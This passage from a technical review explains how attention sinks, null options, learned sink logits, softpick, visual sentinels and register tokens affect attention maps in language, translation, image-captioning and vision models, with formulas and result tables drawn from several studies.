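$$P(e_i \mid f) = \frac{t(f \mid e_i)}{t(f \mid \text{NULL}) + \sum_{l=1}^{n} t(f \mid e_l)}$$

where t(f | e) is the learned probability that e produces f. This is a softmax with a null token, with the logarithm of t as the score. Suppose t for "la" is 0.06 from NULL, 0.008 from "music" and 0.001 from each of the other two words (invented figures). NULL then gets 0.06/0.07, or 86%. If the English sentence had contained "the", that word would probably have taken most of the share, so the result depends on both sentences.

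NULL appears in every training sentence, so it comes to account for French words that occur regardless of what the English says. Its probabilities must also sum to one over the French vocabulary, so it can't be a likely source of every word at once, a limit that doesn't apply to a null token in an attention layer.

### The visual sentinel

Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Knowing When to Look*, gave an image-captioning model a similar choice. The model writes a caption one word at a time with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that carries a hidden state h_t and a memory cell μ_t from word to word. At each step it attends to a 7 by 7 grid of image regions. Words such as "of" need little from the image, so Lu and colleagues added a *visual sentinel*, a vector u_t drawn from the memory cell:

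$$g_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1}), \qquad u_t = g_t \odot \tanh(\mu_t)$$

Here x_t is the input at step t, the W are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The sentinel then competes with the region vectors v_i. A small network scores each of them against the hidden state:

$$z_{t,i} = w \cdot \tanh(W_v v_i + W_g h_t), \qquad z_{t,0} = w \cdot \tanh(W_s u_t + W_g h_t)$$

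A softmax over all 50 scores gives the sentinel a weight β_t, which is its null mass. The model mixes the sentinel with c_t, the ordinary attention average over the 49 regions, and predicts the next word from the result:

$$\hat c_t = \beta_t u_t + (1 - \beta_t)\, c_t, \qquad p_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_p(\hat c_t + h_t)\big)$$

The factor 1 − β_t is the same gate that a zero-value sink produces, but the sentinel fills the remaining share, β_t, with information about the caption so far. Unlike a null token, the sentinel changes from word to word.

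Lu and colleagues call 1 − β_t the visual grounding probability. In their examples, it was above 0.9 for words such as "red", "doughnuts" and "snowboard", low for "the", "of" and "to", and in between for words such as "crossing" and "during". The probability for the same word could also vary with context. "A" drew heavily on the image at the start of a caption, where the model has to determine whether there is one object or several, but much less in "on a table".

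The gate reflects how much the image helps the model predict the next word, given the words before it, so a word for a visible object can still have a high null mass. "Phone", for example, had a fairly low grounding probability because it so often follows "cell". Grounding probabilities also vary with the training data. When Lu and colleagues ranked the words common to COCO and Flickr30k by grounding probability, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.483. "Sheep" scored high on COCO and low on Flickr30k, and "hair" did the reverse.

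The captions improved with the sentinel. CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption agrees with several written by people, rose from 1.029 to 1.085 on COCO and from 0.493 to 0.531 on Flickr30k. Unlike the X-ray token, the sentinel shows no drawback here, but some of the gain may come from the extra parameters and the new route from memory to predictions that it gives the model.

The maps improved less. For each object word, Lu and colleagues kept the parts of the map above a brightness threshold, drew a box around the largest connected area, and measured its overlap with the object's true box. The average overlap, calculated as in the X-ray study, rose from 0.362 to 0.373. They had first rescaled every map to a maximum of 1, so the gain can't come from the sentinel merely shrinking the weights. But each model wrote its own captions, so the two averages cover slightly different sets of words.

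For the word "of", the model without a sentinel spread its attention around the borders and corners of the image, much as GLoRIA did with X-rays. Lu and colleagues argue that such words give the attention layer misleading signals during training. According to their equations, the sentinel would weaken these signals. If β_t is 0.9 for "of", only a tenth of the usual gradient reaches the image average, so the word has less influence on how the model learns to attend. A null option can therefore change the scores themselves, and with them the pattern inside the map. The evidence for this is a few example images and the small gain in overlap.

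### Translation heads that switch off

Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021), in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units*, replaced softmax with ReLU, so a head's weights no longer have to sum to one. They call this *rectified linear attention* (ReLA). The *null rate* is the share of queries for which a head's weights are all zero.

Swapping in ReLU alone made training fail, because the outputs varied too much in size. Zhang and colleagues solved this by joining the outputs of all the heads into one vector z and rescaling it:

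$$\text{output} = \sigma(w \odot z) \odot \frac{z}{\text{RMS}(z)} \odot \gamma$$

RMS is the root mean square of the coordinates, and w and γ are learned vectors. A head that outputs zero stays at zero. Because the normalization divides all the heads by the same RMS, the division doesn't scale a weak head up to match a strong one.

In an English-to-German model with six layers of eight heads, null attention in the cross-attention was most common in the middle of the network. Heads in the third layer had specialised:

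- Two heads followed the correspondence between German and English words, to different degrees.
- One was off for 83% of queries and tended to switch on after the model had produced a verb.
- One was off for 95% of queries, but almost never after a comma, when it attended to the matching clause boundary in the English.

These heads resemble the active and dormant heads in Llama, except that a dormant ReLA head leaves an empty row in its map instead of a bright stripe on the first token. Nearly every query still had at least one active head in each layer, so the model almost always attended to the English sentence.

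Zhang and colleagues then shuffled the German sentences so that each one was paired with the wrong English sentence. The cross-attention null rate rose clearly across the layers. The German words had not changed, so the increase must come from the mismatch and not from the wording alone. The X-ray study has no equivalent test of its null mass, in which the same sentences would be paired with the wrong X-rays.

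They also ranked the 4.5 million training pairs by null rate and checked 100 pairs sampled from the 10,000 lowest and 100 from the 10,000 highest. About 95% of the low-null pairs were correct translations, compared with about 1% of the high-null pairs. The bad pairs included text in the wrong language and translations with added material, which conventional filters often miss. Each group of 10,000 is only about 0.2% of the data, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the null rate separates ordinary pairs.

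To see whether the maps had become more accurate, Zhang and colleagues compared them with word alignments marked by people. The *alignment error rate* (AER) is

$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

where A is the set of links taken from the model, S the links that the annotators were sure of, and P those they considered at least possible. A translation model reads in the previous word as it predicts the next, so each row of weights can belong to either word. The table gives both versions, as percentages averaged over the six layers and three training runs:

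| Attention function | Predicted word, heads averaged | Predicted word, best head | Input word, heads averaged | Input word, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.0 | 67.5 | 79.4 | 54.3 |
| Sparsemax | 78.2 | 67.9 | 82.3 | 55.0 |
| 1.5-entmax | 78.8 | 67.7 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| ReLA | 64.5 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 52.4 |

Sparsemax and 1.5-entmax set low weights to exactly zero but keep the total at one. They did no better than softmax, which suggests that ReLA's advantage comes from dropping the fixed total rather than from sparsity, though its extra rescaling and gate could also contribute. The advantage is largest when the heads are averaged. This is consistent with idle heads dropping out of a layer's map, much as words with nothing to find counted for less in the sentence's map in the two-word X-ray example. The error rate is still 52% to 64%, far too high for the alignments to be reliable.

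Replacing softmax with ReLA barely changed translation quality, as measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. On English to German, the score was 26.9 with softmax, 26.6 with ReLA in every attention layer, and 27.0 with ReLA only in the cross-attention. On four other language pairs, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.7.

### The end-of-sentence token as a substitute

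Translation models with ordinary softmax have no built-in way to skip the source sentence, so they learn one. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that they use the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop. The value vectors of these tokens have a length close to zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing, which makes them no-op sinks. A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the translation so far. When it attends to the end-of-sentence token, it relies less on the source and more on the translation so far, which is much the same choice that the visual sentinel offers.

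When Ferrando and Costa-jussà masked these tokens before reading off alignments, the error rate fell considerably. This implies that many words had a real counterpart in the source sentence even though most of their attention went to the sink. The model could predict these words without attending to the source, as with "phone" after "cell".

To find which source word matches a given word, a reader should therefore set the sink aside and look at the remaining weights. The sink should stay in the map when judging whether the model relied on the source at that moment, since a large weight on the sink indicates that it relied little on the source. Masking the sink would make the model look more dependent on the source text than it was.

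### Visual sinks in chat models

Chat models that accept images have similar sinks among the image patches. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, drew attention maps for individual words in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that some irrelevant patches stayed bright whatever the word. For example, the same irrelevant patches were bright in the maps for "knife" and "cup".

These patches have extreme values in the same few coordinates as the beginning-of-sequence token, the usual sink in language models. Kang and colleagues turned this into a test. For a patch with the internal vector x of D coordinates,

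$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \text{sink coordinates}} \frac{\lvert x_d \rvert}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

and a patch counts as a *visual sink* if φ is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the sink coordinates are numbers 1,415 and 2,533 out of 4,096. A value of 20 means that a single coordinate accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. Among patches that received a lot of attention, the measure separated the irrelevant ones from the relevant ones cleanly, and removing the visual sinks did not hurt the model's performance.

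The test uses only the patch's own vector, not the word, so it finds the part of the map that doesn't depend on the text. Someone reading a map from an existing model can leave those patches out without retraining the model. But this removes only the patches the test identifies, so if a word matches nothing in the image, the heatmap will still highlight some of the remaining ones.

Kang and colleagues also moved the sinks' attention to other image patches in selected heads, and report better results on a wide range of tasks. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Deceive Me*, used a variant to protect models from users who mislead them. In their test, they first ask a multiple-choice question about an image, then add a false statement, such as that there are two pineapples when there is one. In their example, the tokens of the false statement attended mainly to irrelevant patches. Their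 method moves attention weight from sinks in the text to the non-sink patches, in proportion to the weight each patch already had. With this change, LLaVA-1.5-7B was misled 48.2% less often.

In that case, the fault to correct was dependence on text. The proportional rule also leaves the pattern of attention among the ordinary patches unchanged in the layer where it acts, so a rescaled heatmap would show that the sinks had disappeared but not that the image now receives a larger share of attention.

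### Template tokens that carry meaning

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tokens that absorb surplus attention but, unlike those discussed so far, contribute a great deal. The model studied is Qwen-Image, which generates a picture by removing noise in steps. A language model first encodes the prompt, wrapped in the fixed markers of a chat format. It passes five of these template tokens to the image generator along with the prompt. There, each image position attends to the prompt, the template tokens and the rest of the image through a single softmax.

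Over 553 short prompts, the template tokens received 0.19 of the attention from image positions and the prompt's own words 0.046. The rest stayed within the image. With longer prompts, the words overtook the template tokens in total, but each template token still received six to seven times as much as the average prompt token:

| Prompt set | Average prompt length in tokens | Template tokens' share of attention to text | Attention per template token relative to prompt token |
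|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 7.9 | 76% | 6.4 times |
| Qwen-Image-Bench (Chinese) | 60.5 | 36% | 6.2 times |
| DPG-Bench | 82.1 | 29% | 7.2 times |

The template tokens hold little information when they enter the generator. Replacing one prompt's template tokens with another's did not change the object in the picture. Li and colleagues also replaced the template tokens of 40 prompts with the average of those from 100 other prompts. The median similarity to the original picture was 0.99, though a few pictures changed drastically.

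Li and colleagues found a different result inside the generator. They ran the prompts "An apple" and "A banana" and copied the queries, keys and values of individual heads from the banana run into the apple run. The heads that attend most to the prompt did not seem to determine the object. When those heads were copied first, the picture drifted towards the portrait of a person that the model produces from an empty prompt. When the heads that attend least to the prompt were copied first, the apple turned into a banana after about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

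They then blocked the template tokens' own attention. The apple remained when these tokens could not attend to the prompt, but disappeared within the first two blocks of the network when they could not attend to the image. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt shapes the image positions in the first block, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the image in the second, and later blocks read it from the template tokens.

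The generated image can therefore depend heavily on the text even when an attention map shows hardly any attention to the prompt. It would be a mistake to treat the 0.19 as null mass, although the weights alone don't distinguish it from a no-op sink. Two other image generators, FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, showed the same concentration on template tokens and gave similar results when Li and colleagues copied heads.

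The copying and blocking experiments used one step of noise removal and a few prompt pairs. Replacing only the template tokens' queries, keys and values with those from the banana run disrupted the apple early but never produced a banana. Li and colleagues infer that the image positions also carry much of the object's identity.

Switching heads off gives a rough idea of how much the template tokens matter. The full model scored 76.1 on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects appear. With the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt switched off for the last 80% of the steps, it scored 75.5. Removing the 288 heads that attend most to the template tokens instead lowered the score to 69.6. Removing 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3, probably because they included heads that assemble the picture from its parts.

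## Learned sinks in language models and their attention maps

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models with a null option in every attention head. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned bias in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to attend to no tokens. This bias is the learned sink logit described earlier. The larger model has 64 heads in each of its 36 layers, so these biases make up only 2,304 of its 116.8 billion parameters.

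The learned biases may matter more in gpt-oss than they would in most models, because alternate layers limit each token's attention to a window of 128 tokens. In a long text, most tokens in those layers can't attend to the first token, where ordinary models usually put unneeded attention. Xiao and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B failed badly when they cut off its access to the opening tokens. The gpt-oss model card doesn't give the limited window as the reason for the biases, and it reports no comparison with a version trained without them.

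Later open models differ on this point. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink and Qwen3-Next has an output gate, as Fu and colleagues describe. MiniMax tested a learned sink but left it out of the attention design used in MiniMax-M3.

### A sink that works as a threshold

The most direct evidence on interpretability comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each component then connects to few others, which makes it easier to trace how the model performs a task.

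Gao and colleagues looked for the *circuit* for a task, the smallest part of the model that can do it, by fixing as many components as possible at their average activation while keeping the error low. When they instead disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse on the task. Some of their models had a learned sink logit in each head, which they found made the attention circuits cleaner without substantially affecting the loss.

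One of these circuits shows what the sink can do. The model has to finish a Python list with one closing bracket if the list is flat, or two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that it does so in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a few coordinates of the residual stream, which mark the token as a bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 spreads its attention evenly over the text so far. Its output is the average of the bracket signal, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
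3. A head in layer 4 uses this depth as its query. In a flat list, the scores fall far below the sink logit and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, they rise far above it, and the head writes a signal that makes the model produce two brackets.

The gate identity explains the third step, since it gives the share of attention that stays on real tokens as σ(ln Z − s₀). Suppose that only one key matters, that its score is 100 times the average bracket signal, and that the sink logit is 7 (all invented figures):

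| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Score | Share on real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 20 | 5 | 0.12 |
| Nested | 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Nested, but longer | 2 | 40 | 5 | 0.12 |

A small difference in the average becomes a nearly on-or-off output. Ordinary softmax can't do this when the real keys are all alike, because raising every score equally leaves the weights unchanged. The learned sink gives the head a fixed reference point. Without it, the head would have to use a real token with a different key, as heads with a first-token sink seem to do.

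The last row of the table shows a mistake that Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit. The second step takes an average, so a long list dilutes the bracket signal, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. They also got it to close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Diluting the signal also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models.

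In this circuit, the layer 4 head transmits information through how much attention it places outside the sink, so the null mass is the most informative part of its attention map. A map rescaled to the full range of colours would hide that amount, and could look much the same for a flat list as for a nested one.

A circuit can be readable without a learned sink, however. Gao and colleagues traced another circuit, in a model without learned sinks, that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. Every text in that task contains an opening mark, so the head always has a relevant token to attend to. The bracket head, by contrast, must contribute nothing on some texts, so a null option should help it.

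It is uncertain how far these findings extend to ordinary language models. Most of the models had eight layers and a context of 256 tokens. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability.

### When the first token remains a sink

A learned sink would simplify attention maps most if it completely replaced the first token as a sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports a test of this in a 10-billion-parameter pilot model with the gpt-oss form of the sink. The learned sink only partly replaced the first token, whose stripe persisted mainly in heads where the learned sink received little weight.

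MiniMax's researchers also compared perplexity with and without the learned sink on text from agent tasks, which are multi-step jobs such as fixing software. They left the learned sink out because it did not clearly or consistently improve perplexity, added parameters and complexity, and did not fully suppress the first-token sink. They did not test whether the learned sink made the attention maps easier to read in the heads that used it.

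The persistence of the first-token sink is a practical problem in MiniMax's design, where each query attends to only 16 blocks of 128 tokens to save computation. A small additional network selects the blocks, and it learned to select the first one across all layers and heads, even when nothing forced it to. If that block serves mainly as a sink, it takes up one of the 16 places without supplying information. A learned sink that fully replaced it could free that place for other text.

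Zuhri and colleagues found a similar partial effect when they compared softpick with other attention functions. They trained 340-million-parameter models for 10,000 steps each and measured the sink rate with the usual threshold of 0.3. The rate was 35% with ordinary softmax, 16% with softmax-plus-one and 9% with the gpt-oss sink.

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an extra learned key with a value of zero replaced the first-token sink. Perhaps a null option displaces the first token more completely when its score is more flexible, as a learned key's is. But these results come from different training setups, so the comparison is only suggestive.

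### Testing Miller's prediction about outliers

Miller expected softmax-plus-one to remove the extreme internal values that make language models hard to compress. Zuhri and colleagues' comparison tests this prediction. In the table, *kurtosis* measures how much rare extreme values dominate a set of numbers, and is 3 for a normal distribution. The largest activation is the largest absolute value in the hidden states.

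| Attention function | Sink rate | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Weights exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 6,453 | 270.5 | 0.2% |
| Softmax-plus-one | 16.4% | 574 | 83.9 | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss sink logit | 8.8% | 1,800 | 106.6 | 0.1% |
| Output gate | 2.0% | 136 | 49.1 | 0.7% |
| Rectified softmax | 25.6% | 11,055 | 312.3 | 60.7% |
| Softpick | 0.0% | 282 | 59.1 | 92.7% |

Miller's prediction was largely right. Softmax-plus-one cut the kurtosis by 91% and the largest activation by 69%, and the gpt-oss sink cut them by 72% and 61%. But neither method removed the outliers, and the output gate and softpick reduced both measures further.

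The rectified softmax, the first version of softpick, still has weights that sum to one. It produced many weights of exactly zero, but its outliers were worse than those of ordinary softmax. Zero weights are therefore not enough to prevent outliers, which supports Miller's view that the fixed sum is the main cause.

Sinks and outliers don't always decline together, so neither reliably predicts the other. The gpt-oss model had about half as many first-token sinks as the softmax-plus-one model, but three times the kurtosis.

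The runs were also short. When Zuhri and colleagues trained an ordinary softmax model of the same size for 100,000 steps, its sink rate reached 63% and its kurtosis reached 33,511. The other models might also have changed with longer training. Softpick is the only alternative in the table with results from a run of that length, and its sink rate was zero and its kurtosis was 341.

### Softpick's empty maps

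Softpick changes the appearance of attention maps more than a learned sink does, because it can set every weight in a row to zero. In the fully trained model with 340 million parameters, over 99% of attention weights were exactly zero. Zuhri and colleagues describe softpick's maps as more legible. In one of their examples, layer 10, head 4 of the softmax model attended almost entirely to the first token. The head in the same position in the softpick model was inactive for one text and attended to a few specific tokens in two others.

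The softpick maps contain fewer bright areas, but the two models were trained separately, so heads with the same number may not do the same job. Zuhri and colleagues also didn't test whether people could predict a head's behaviour better from the softpick maps.

A head whose attention map looks empty on a handful of texts may still be needed for others. Zuhri and colleagues call a head *dead* if its output is almost exactly zero for at least 95% of tokens. By the end of training, 9% of heads in the smaller model and 21% of those in a model with 1.8 billion parameters met this definition. Switching these heads off completely hardly changed the larger model, but it raised the smaller model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 26.5 to 65.4. Some of the smaller model's dead heads were evidently important for the few tokens that activated them, like the translation head that switched on mainly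 after commas.

Softpick also has a problem with long inputs. A strongly negative score adds almost nothing to the denominator of ordinary softmax, but adds nearly 1 to softpick's. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 3 and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have scores of −10:

$$\text{softmax: } \frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 1000\,e^{-10}} \approx 0.998, \qquad\qquad \text{softpick: } \frac{e^{3}-1}{(e^{3}-1) + 1000\,(1-e^{-10})} \approx 0.019$$

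Softpick correctly gives the irrelevant tokens no weight, but those tokens still reduce the relevant token's weight to about 2%. Zuhri and colleagues call this *underscoring* and noticed unusually low weights in heads that retrieve a single token. A rescaled heatmap would show that token in the brightest colour and hide how little of its value the head passes on.

Zuhri and colleagues suggest underscoring and dead heads as explanations for softpick's weaker results in the larger model. With 340 million parameters, softpick's final training loss was only 0.004 higher than softmax's. With 1.8 billion, it was 0.12 higher, and accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, was 43.5% with softpick and 49.4% with softmax. The share of dead heads was still falling when training ended, so longer training might narrow the gap. Softpick produced the clearest attention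 maps in this comparison, but its loss of accuracy relative to softmax grew with model size.

### Where the weight goes

Luo and colleagues report figures that can be used to check whether a first-token sink's weight moves to the null option when the sink disappears. They worked with *attention residuals*, a design in which each layer uses a second softmax to set how much it takes from each earlier layer, instead of adding their outputs together. The weights in this second softmax also have a fixed total, so the model can't easily ignore all the earlier layers either.

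Luo and colleagues converted existing language models to this design and trained them for another 500 steps. The change made both sinks and outliers much worse. They then replaced both softmaxes with softmax-plus-one and connected the two levels, a method they call *OASIS*. If most heads in a layer send their attention to the null option, that layer probably has little to contribute, so later layers should take less from it. For each earlier layer i, OASIS averages the null mass over the heads to get ψ_i, and adjusts the layer's score g_i:

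$$g_i^{\text{new}} = g_i - \beta\,(\psi_i - \bar\psi)$$

Here ψ̄ is the average of ψ over the earlier layers, and β is a learned number that sets the strength of the adjustment. The null mass thus becomes a signal that the model itself uses. The table shows how the attention was divided, averaged over all layers, heads and positions:

| Model | Version | First token | Null option | All other tokens |
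|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | 0.106 | none | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Attention residuals | 0.499 | none | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | OASIS | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.998 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Original | 0.109 | none | 0.891 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Attention residuals | 0.563 | none | 0.437 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | OASIS | 0.010 | 0.219 | 0.772 |

OASIS almost eliminated the first-token sink in both models. In LLaMA, the null option received about 40% of the weight that the first token lost. In Qwen, it received almost none, and the rest moved to other tokens. Attention also became much more spread out in both models, with the entropy of the attention weights more than doubling.

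Qwen puts about as little attention on the null option as softmax-plus-one would if 2,500 real tokens all had scores of 0, so this is little evidence that the model had learned to attend to nothing. A map without a bright stripe can therefore mean that the model has spread its unneeded attention over the real tokens, which may be harder to notice than a sink.

LLaMA's average of 0.219 is hard to interpret without a breakdown by layer or head. It could mean that about a fifth of the heads discard all their attention, or that every head discards about a fifth of its attention, and these would produce very different maps. OASIS calculates ψ for every layer and position as it runs, so anyone using it could record the breakdown.

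Luo and colleagues' results also bear on Miller's prediction. With attention residuals, storing LLaMA's weights and activations in 8 bits raised its perplexity from 9.0 to 30.2. Using softmax-plus-one only in the ordinary attention reduced the 8-bit perplexity to 10.4, and OASIS reduced it to 8.2. But the original LLaMA's perplexity rose only from 9.1 to 9.5. Softmax-plus-one therefore mostly repaired damage that attention residuals had caused, which supports Miller's explanation but doesn't show that every softmax model needs the repair.

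The benefit of connecting the two levels is less certain. With Qwen stored in 4 bits, softmax-plus-one at both levels raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45.7% to 54.2%, and adding the connection raised it to 58.9%. Yet β starts at about 0.007, so at first it can change the ratio between two layers' weights by less than 1%. Unless β grew greatly in 500 steps, the connection seems unlikely to have had so large an effect, especially in a model with a null mass of 0.0004. Luo and colleagues warn that too much null mass could suppress weak but useful signals or change how attention maps should be interpreted.

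### Whether heads specialise

A null option might also make maps easier to read by letting each head specialize in one job. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this mathematically. In its task, one token in each sequence carries a signal, the rest are random noise, and the model must output the token with the signal. The signal combines a few hidden features differently in each sequence. Each head scores the tokens against its own learned vector, and the model averages the outputs of its H heads.

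They call one of their attention functions softmax-1, but it gives each head a learned bias b_h in the denominator, so it is a learned sink logit in the terms used here. If s_hj is the score that head h gives to token x_j, the output is

$$o = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} v \sum_j \frac{e^{s_{hj}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_l e^{s_{hl}}}\, x_j$$

The learned number v scales up the result to compensate for heads that are off.

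Suppose the signal is a vector of length 10 that can point in either of two opposite directions, and one head's learned vector matches the first direction. When the signal points in that direction, the right token scores about 100, while the noise tokens mostly score between −20 and 20. When the signal is reversed, the right token scores about −100, so an ordinary softmax head attends to whichever noise token scores highest. With a sink logit of 50, the head attends to the right token in the first case and switches off in the second. Another head can attend to the right token when the signal is reversed, and setting v to 2 compensates for the head that is switched off.

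Sagitova and colleagues proved that when a signal and its opposite can both occur, ordinary softmax has a nonzero minimum error. Giving each head its own fixed multiplier doesn't help, because the same head is useful for some sequences and harmful for others. With a learned sink, the error can approach zero as the signal gets stronger. In their trained models, heads with a learned sink focused more on the one relevant token than ordinary heads did.

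During training, the heads first moved together towards the average signal, then separated, learning the strongest features first. Even heads with a learned sink, which could switch off, ended up with mixtures of features, as did heads with ordinary softmax. With three features, for example, eight softmax heads learned the eight ways of adding or subtracting them. A head might therefore have a clear attention map and still respond to a combination that is difficult to name.

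Sagitova and colleagues found that heads tended to learn single features only when they were made to compete, with every head's weights divided by a total taken over all the heads. The difference also appeared in a task using images of handwritten digits, where ordinary softmax heads learned blends of several digits and competing heads learned recognisable digits. Both the competing heads and those with a learned sink made fewer errors than ordinary softmax heads.

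The model has one layer and no residual stream, so no later layer can remove the noise from its heads. Sagitova and colleagues point out that redundant heads do almost no harm in a different simplified task that other researchers studied. Still, their own result suggests caution about the bracket-counting circuit. The learned sink let that circuit's head stay inactive on flat lists, but the head's single, easily described job may be due more to the sparse weights than to the sink.

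## Register tokens and gates in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents an image with one token per patch, plus a *class token* that starts out the same for every image and gathers a summary of the whole image. To see which parts of an image a model used, researchers usually plot the attention weights that the class token gives to the patches in the last layer. In many models, some of that weight falls on patches of no interest, much as attention falls on the first token in language models. Researchers usually fix this by adding *register tokens*, extra learned tokens that pass through every layer with the patches. Unlike a zero-value sink, a register can hold information about the image, so leaving it out of the map may leave out part of what the model used.

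### Bright patches in the background

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) examined three kinds of model: DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images; OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text; and Meta's DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The attention maps of all three had a few very bright patches, often in plain background, while those of the older DINO had none. In the largest DINOv2 model, the final vectors of these patches were roughly ten times as long as those of other patches. Darcet and colleagues classed patches with vectors longer than 150 as outliers, and these made up 2.37% of all patches.

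The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They tended to occur on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, where losing the local detail would do little harm. To find out what the outliers contained, Darcet and colleagues took single tokens and trained a simple linear classifier, or *probe*, on their vectors:

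| Token used | Position in the image | Type of aircraft | Type of car | ImageNet category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 41.7% | 17.1% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Outlier patch | 22.8% | 79.1% | 85.2% | 69.0% |
| Class token | not tested | 87.3% | 91.5% | 86.0% |

An outlier's vector contains less information about its own patch than an ordinary vector does, and usually much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models reuse redundant patches to store and retrieve global information. A patch of sky that is bright in an attention map may therefore matter to the output because of the global information stored there, rather than anything visible in the patch.

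*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the main results for DINOv2 but found that some do not generalise. Several smaller models, including the base size of OpenCLIP, also have outliers, so size alone doesn't explain them. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, some patches dominate the attention map without having unusually long vectors, so a length threshold would miss them. Models that merge patches as they go deeper also behave differently. In PVT, for example, the outliers encoded position perfectly and were worse than ordinary patches for classifying the image.

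### Moving the information into registers

Darcet and colleagues add the registers just after the model turns the image into patch tokens. Patches and registers can attend to each other in every layer, and the model discards the registers at the end. Nothing in training specifies what a register should contain.

"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares versions of the large DINOv2 model trained with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts. Tasks that need a prediction for every part of the image, such as segmentation, did best with an intermediate number, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more. The paper's other experiments used four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

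The table shows the effect on ImageNet accuracy and on object discovery, in which a method called LOST compares patches to find an object without labels. The object discovery score is the percentage of Pascal VOC 2007 images in which LOST finds an object correctly.

| Model | ImageNet, no registers | ImageNet, registers | Object discovery, no registers | Object discovery, registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
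| DeiT-III | 84.7 | 84.7 | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 | 78.1 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 | 84.8 | 35.3 | 55.4 |

Adding registers did not reduce accuracy, and it greatly improved object discovery in two of the three models. Object discovery got slightly worse in OpenCLIP, although the registers removed the artifacts there too. For that model, Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the value vectors, where the outliers were hardly visible even without registers. This suggests that OpenCLIP's outliers, like no-op sinks, pass on little to the tokens that attend to them. Even with registers, DINOv2 scored below the original DINO's 61.9 on object discovery.

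Baxevanakis and colleagues compared the released DINOv2 models and found that those with registers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on ImageNet at all four sizes. Also giving the registers to the final classifier did not clearly help, so the global information they hold probably overlaps with the class token's.

Another probe identified the type of aircraft from outlier patches 73.3% of the time in a DINOv2 model without registers. In a model with one register, the outliers were gone, and the probe's accuracy from the register was 71.1%. Ordinary patches held much the same information in both models, with accuracy of about 15%. The map became cleaner because the global information had moved from the outlier patches to the register, which is outside the image.

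*ViT-5* (2026) keeps the registers but changes how the model encodes their position. Many newer transformers encode position by rotating queries and keys. Rotating only the patches makes a register match some positions better than others, so ViT-5 gives the registers a separate rotation.

### Registers without retraining

Training a large vision model again just to add registers is expensive. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add one to a finished model. They traced the outliers to a few *register neurons*, units in the feed-forward blocks that become highly active at outlier patches. The method has three steps:

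1. Run a set of images through the model and find the outlier patches by the length of their vectors.
2. Rank the neurons in the layers leading up to the outliers by their average activation at those patches, and keep the highest. Jiang and colleagues kept 10 in the base-size OpenCLIP and 45 in the large DINOv2.
3. Append a token made of zeros. For each register neuron, copy its highest activation into the new token and set its activation everywhere else to zero.

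The outlier then forms in the extra token instead of in the image. The same method can put outliers on any patches, and Jiang and colleagues arranged some in the shape of a heart. They also tested it on photographs of objects with words written across them, which can cause the image–text model CLIP to name the word instead of the object. When they moved outliers onto the words, the rate of this error fell from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the words. An outlier therefore seems to erase the local content of its patch, so a bright outlier in a map is poor evidence that the model used what is pictured there.

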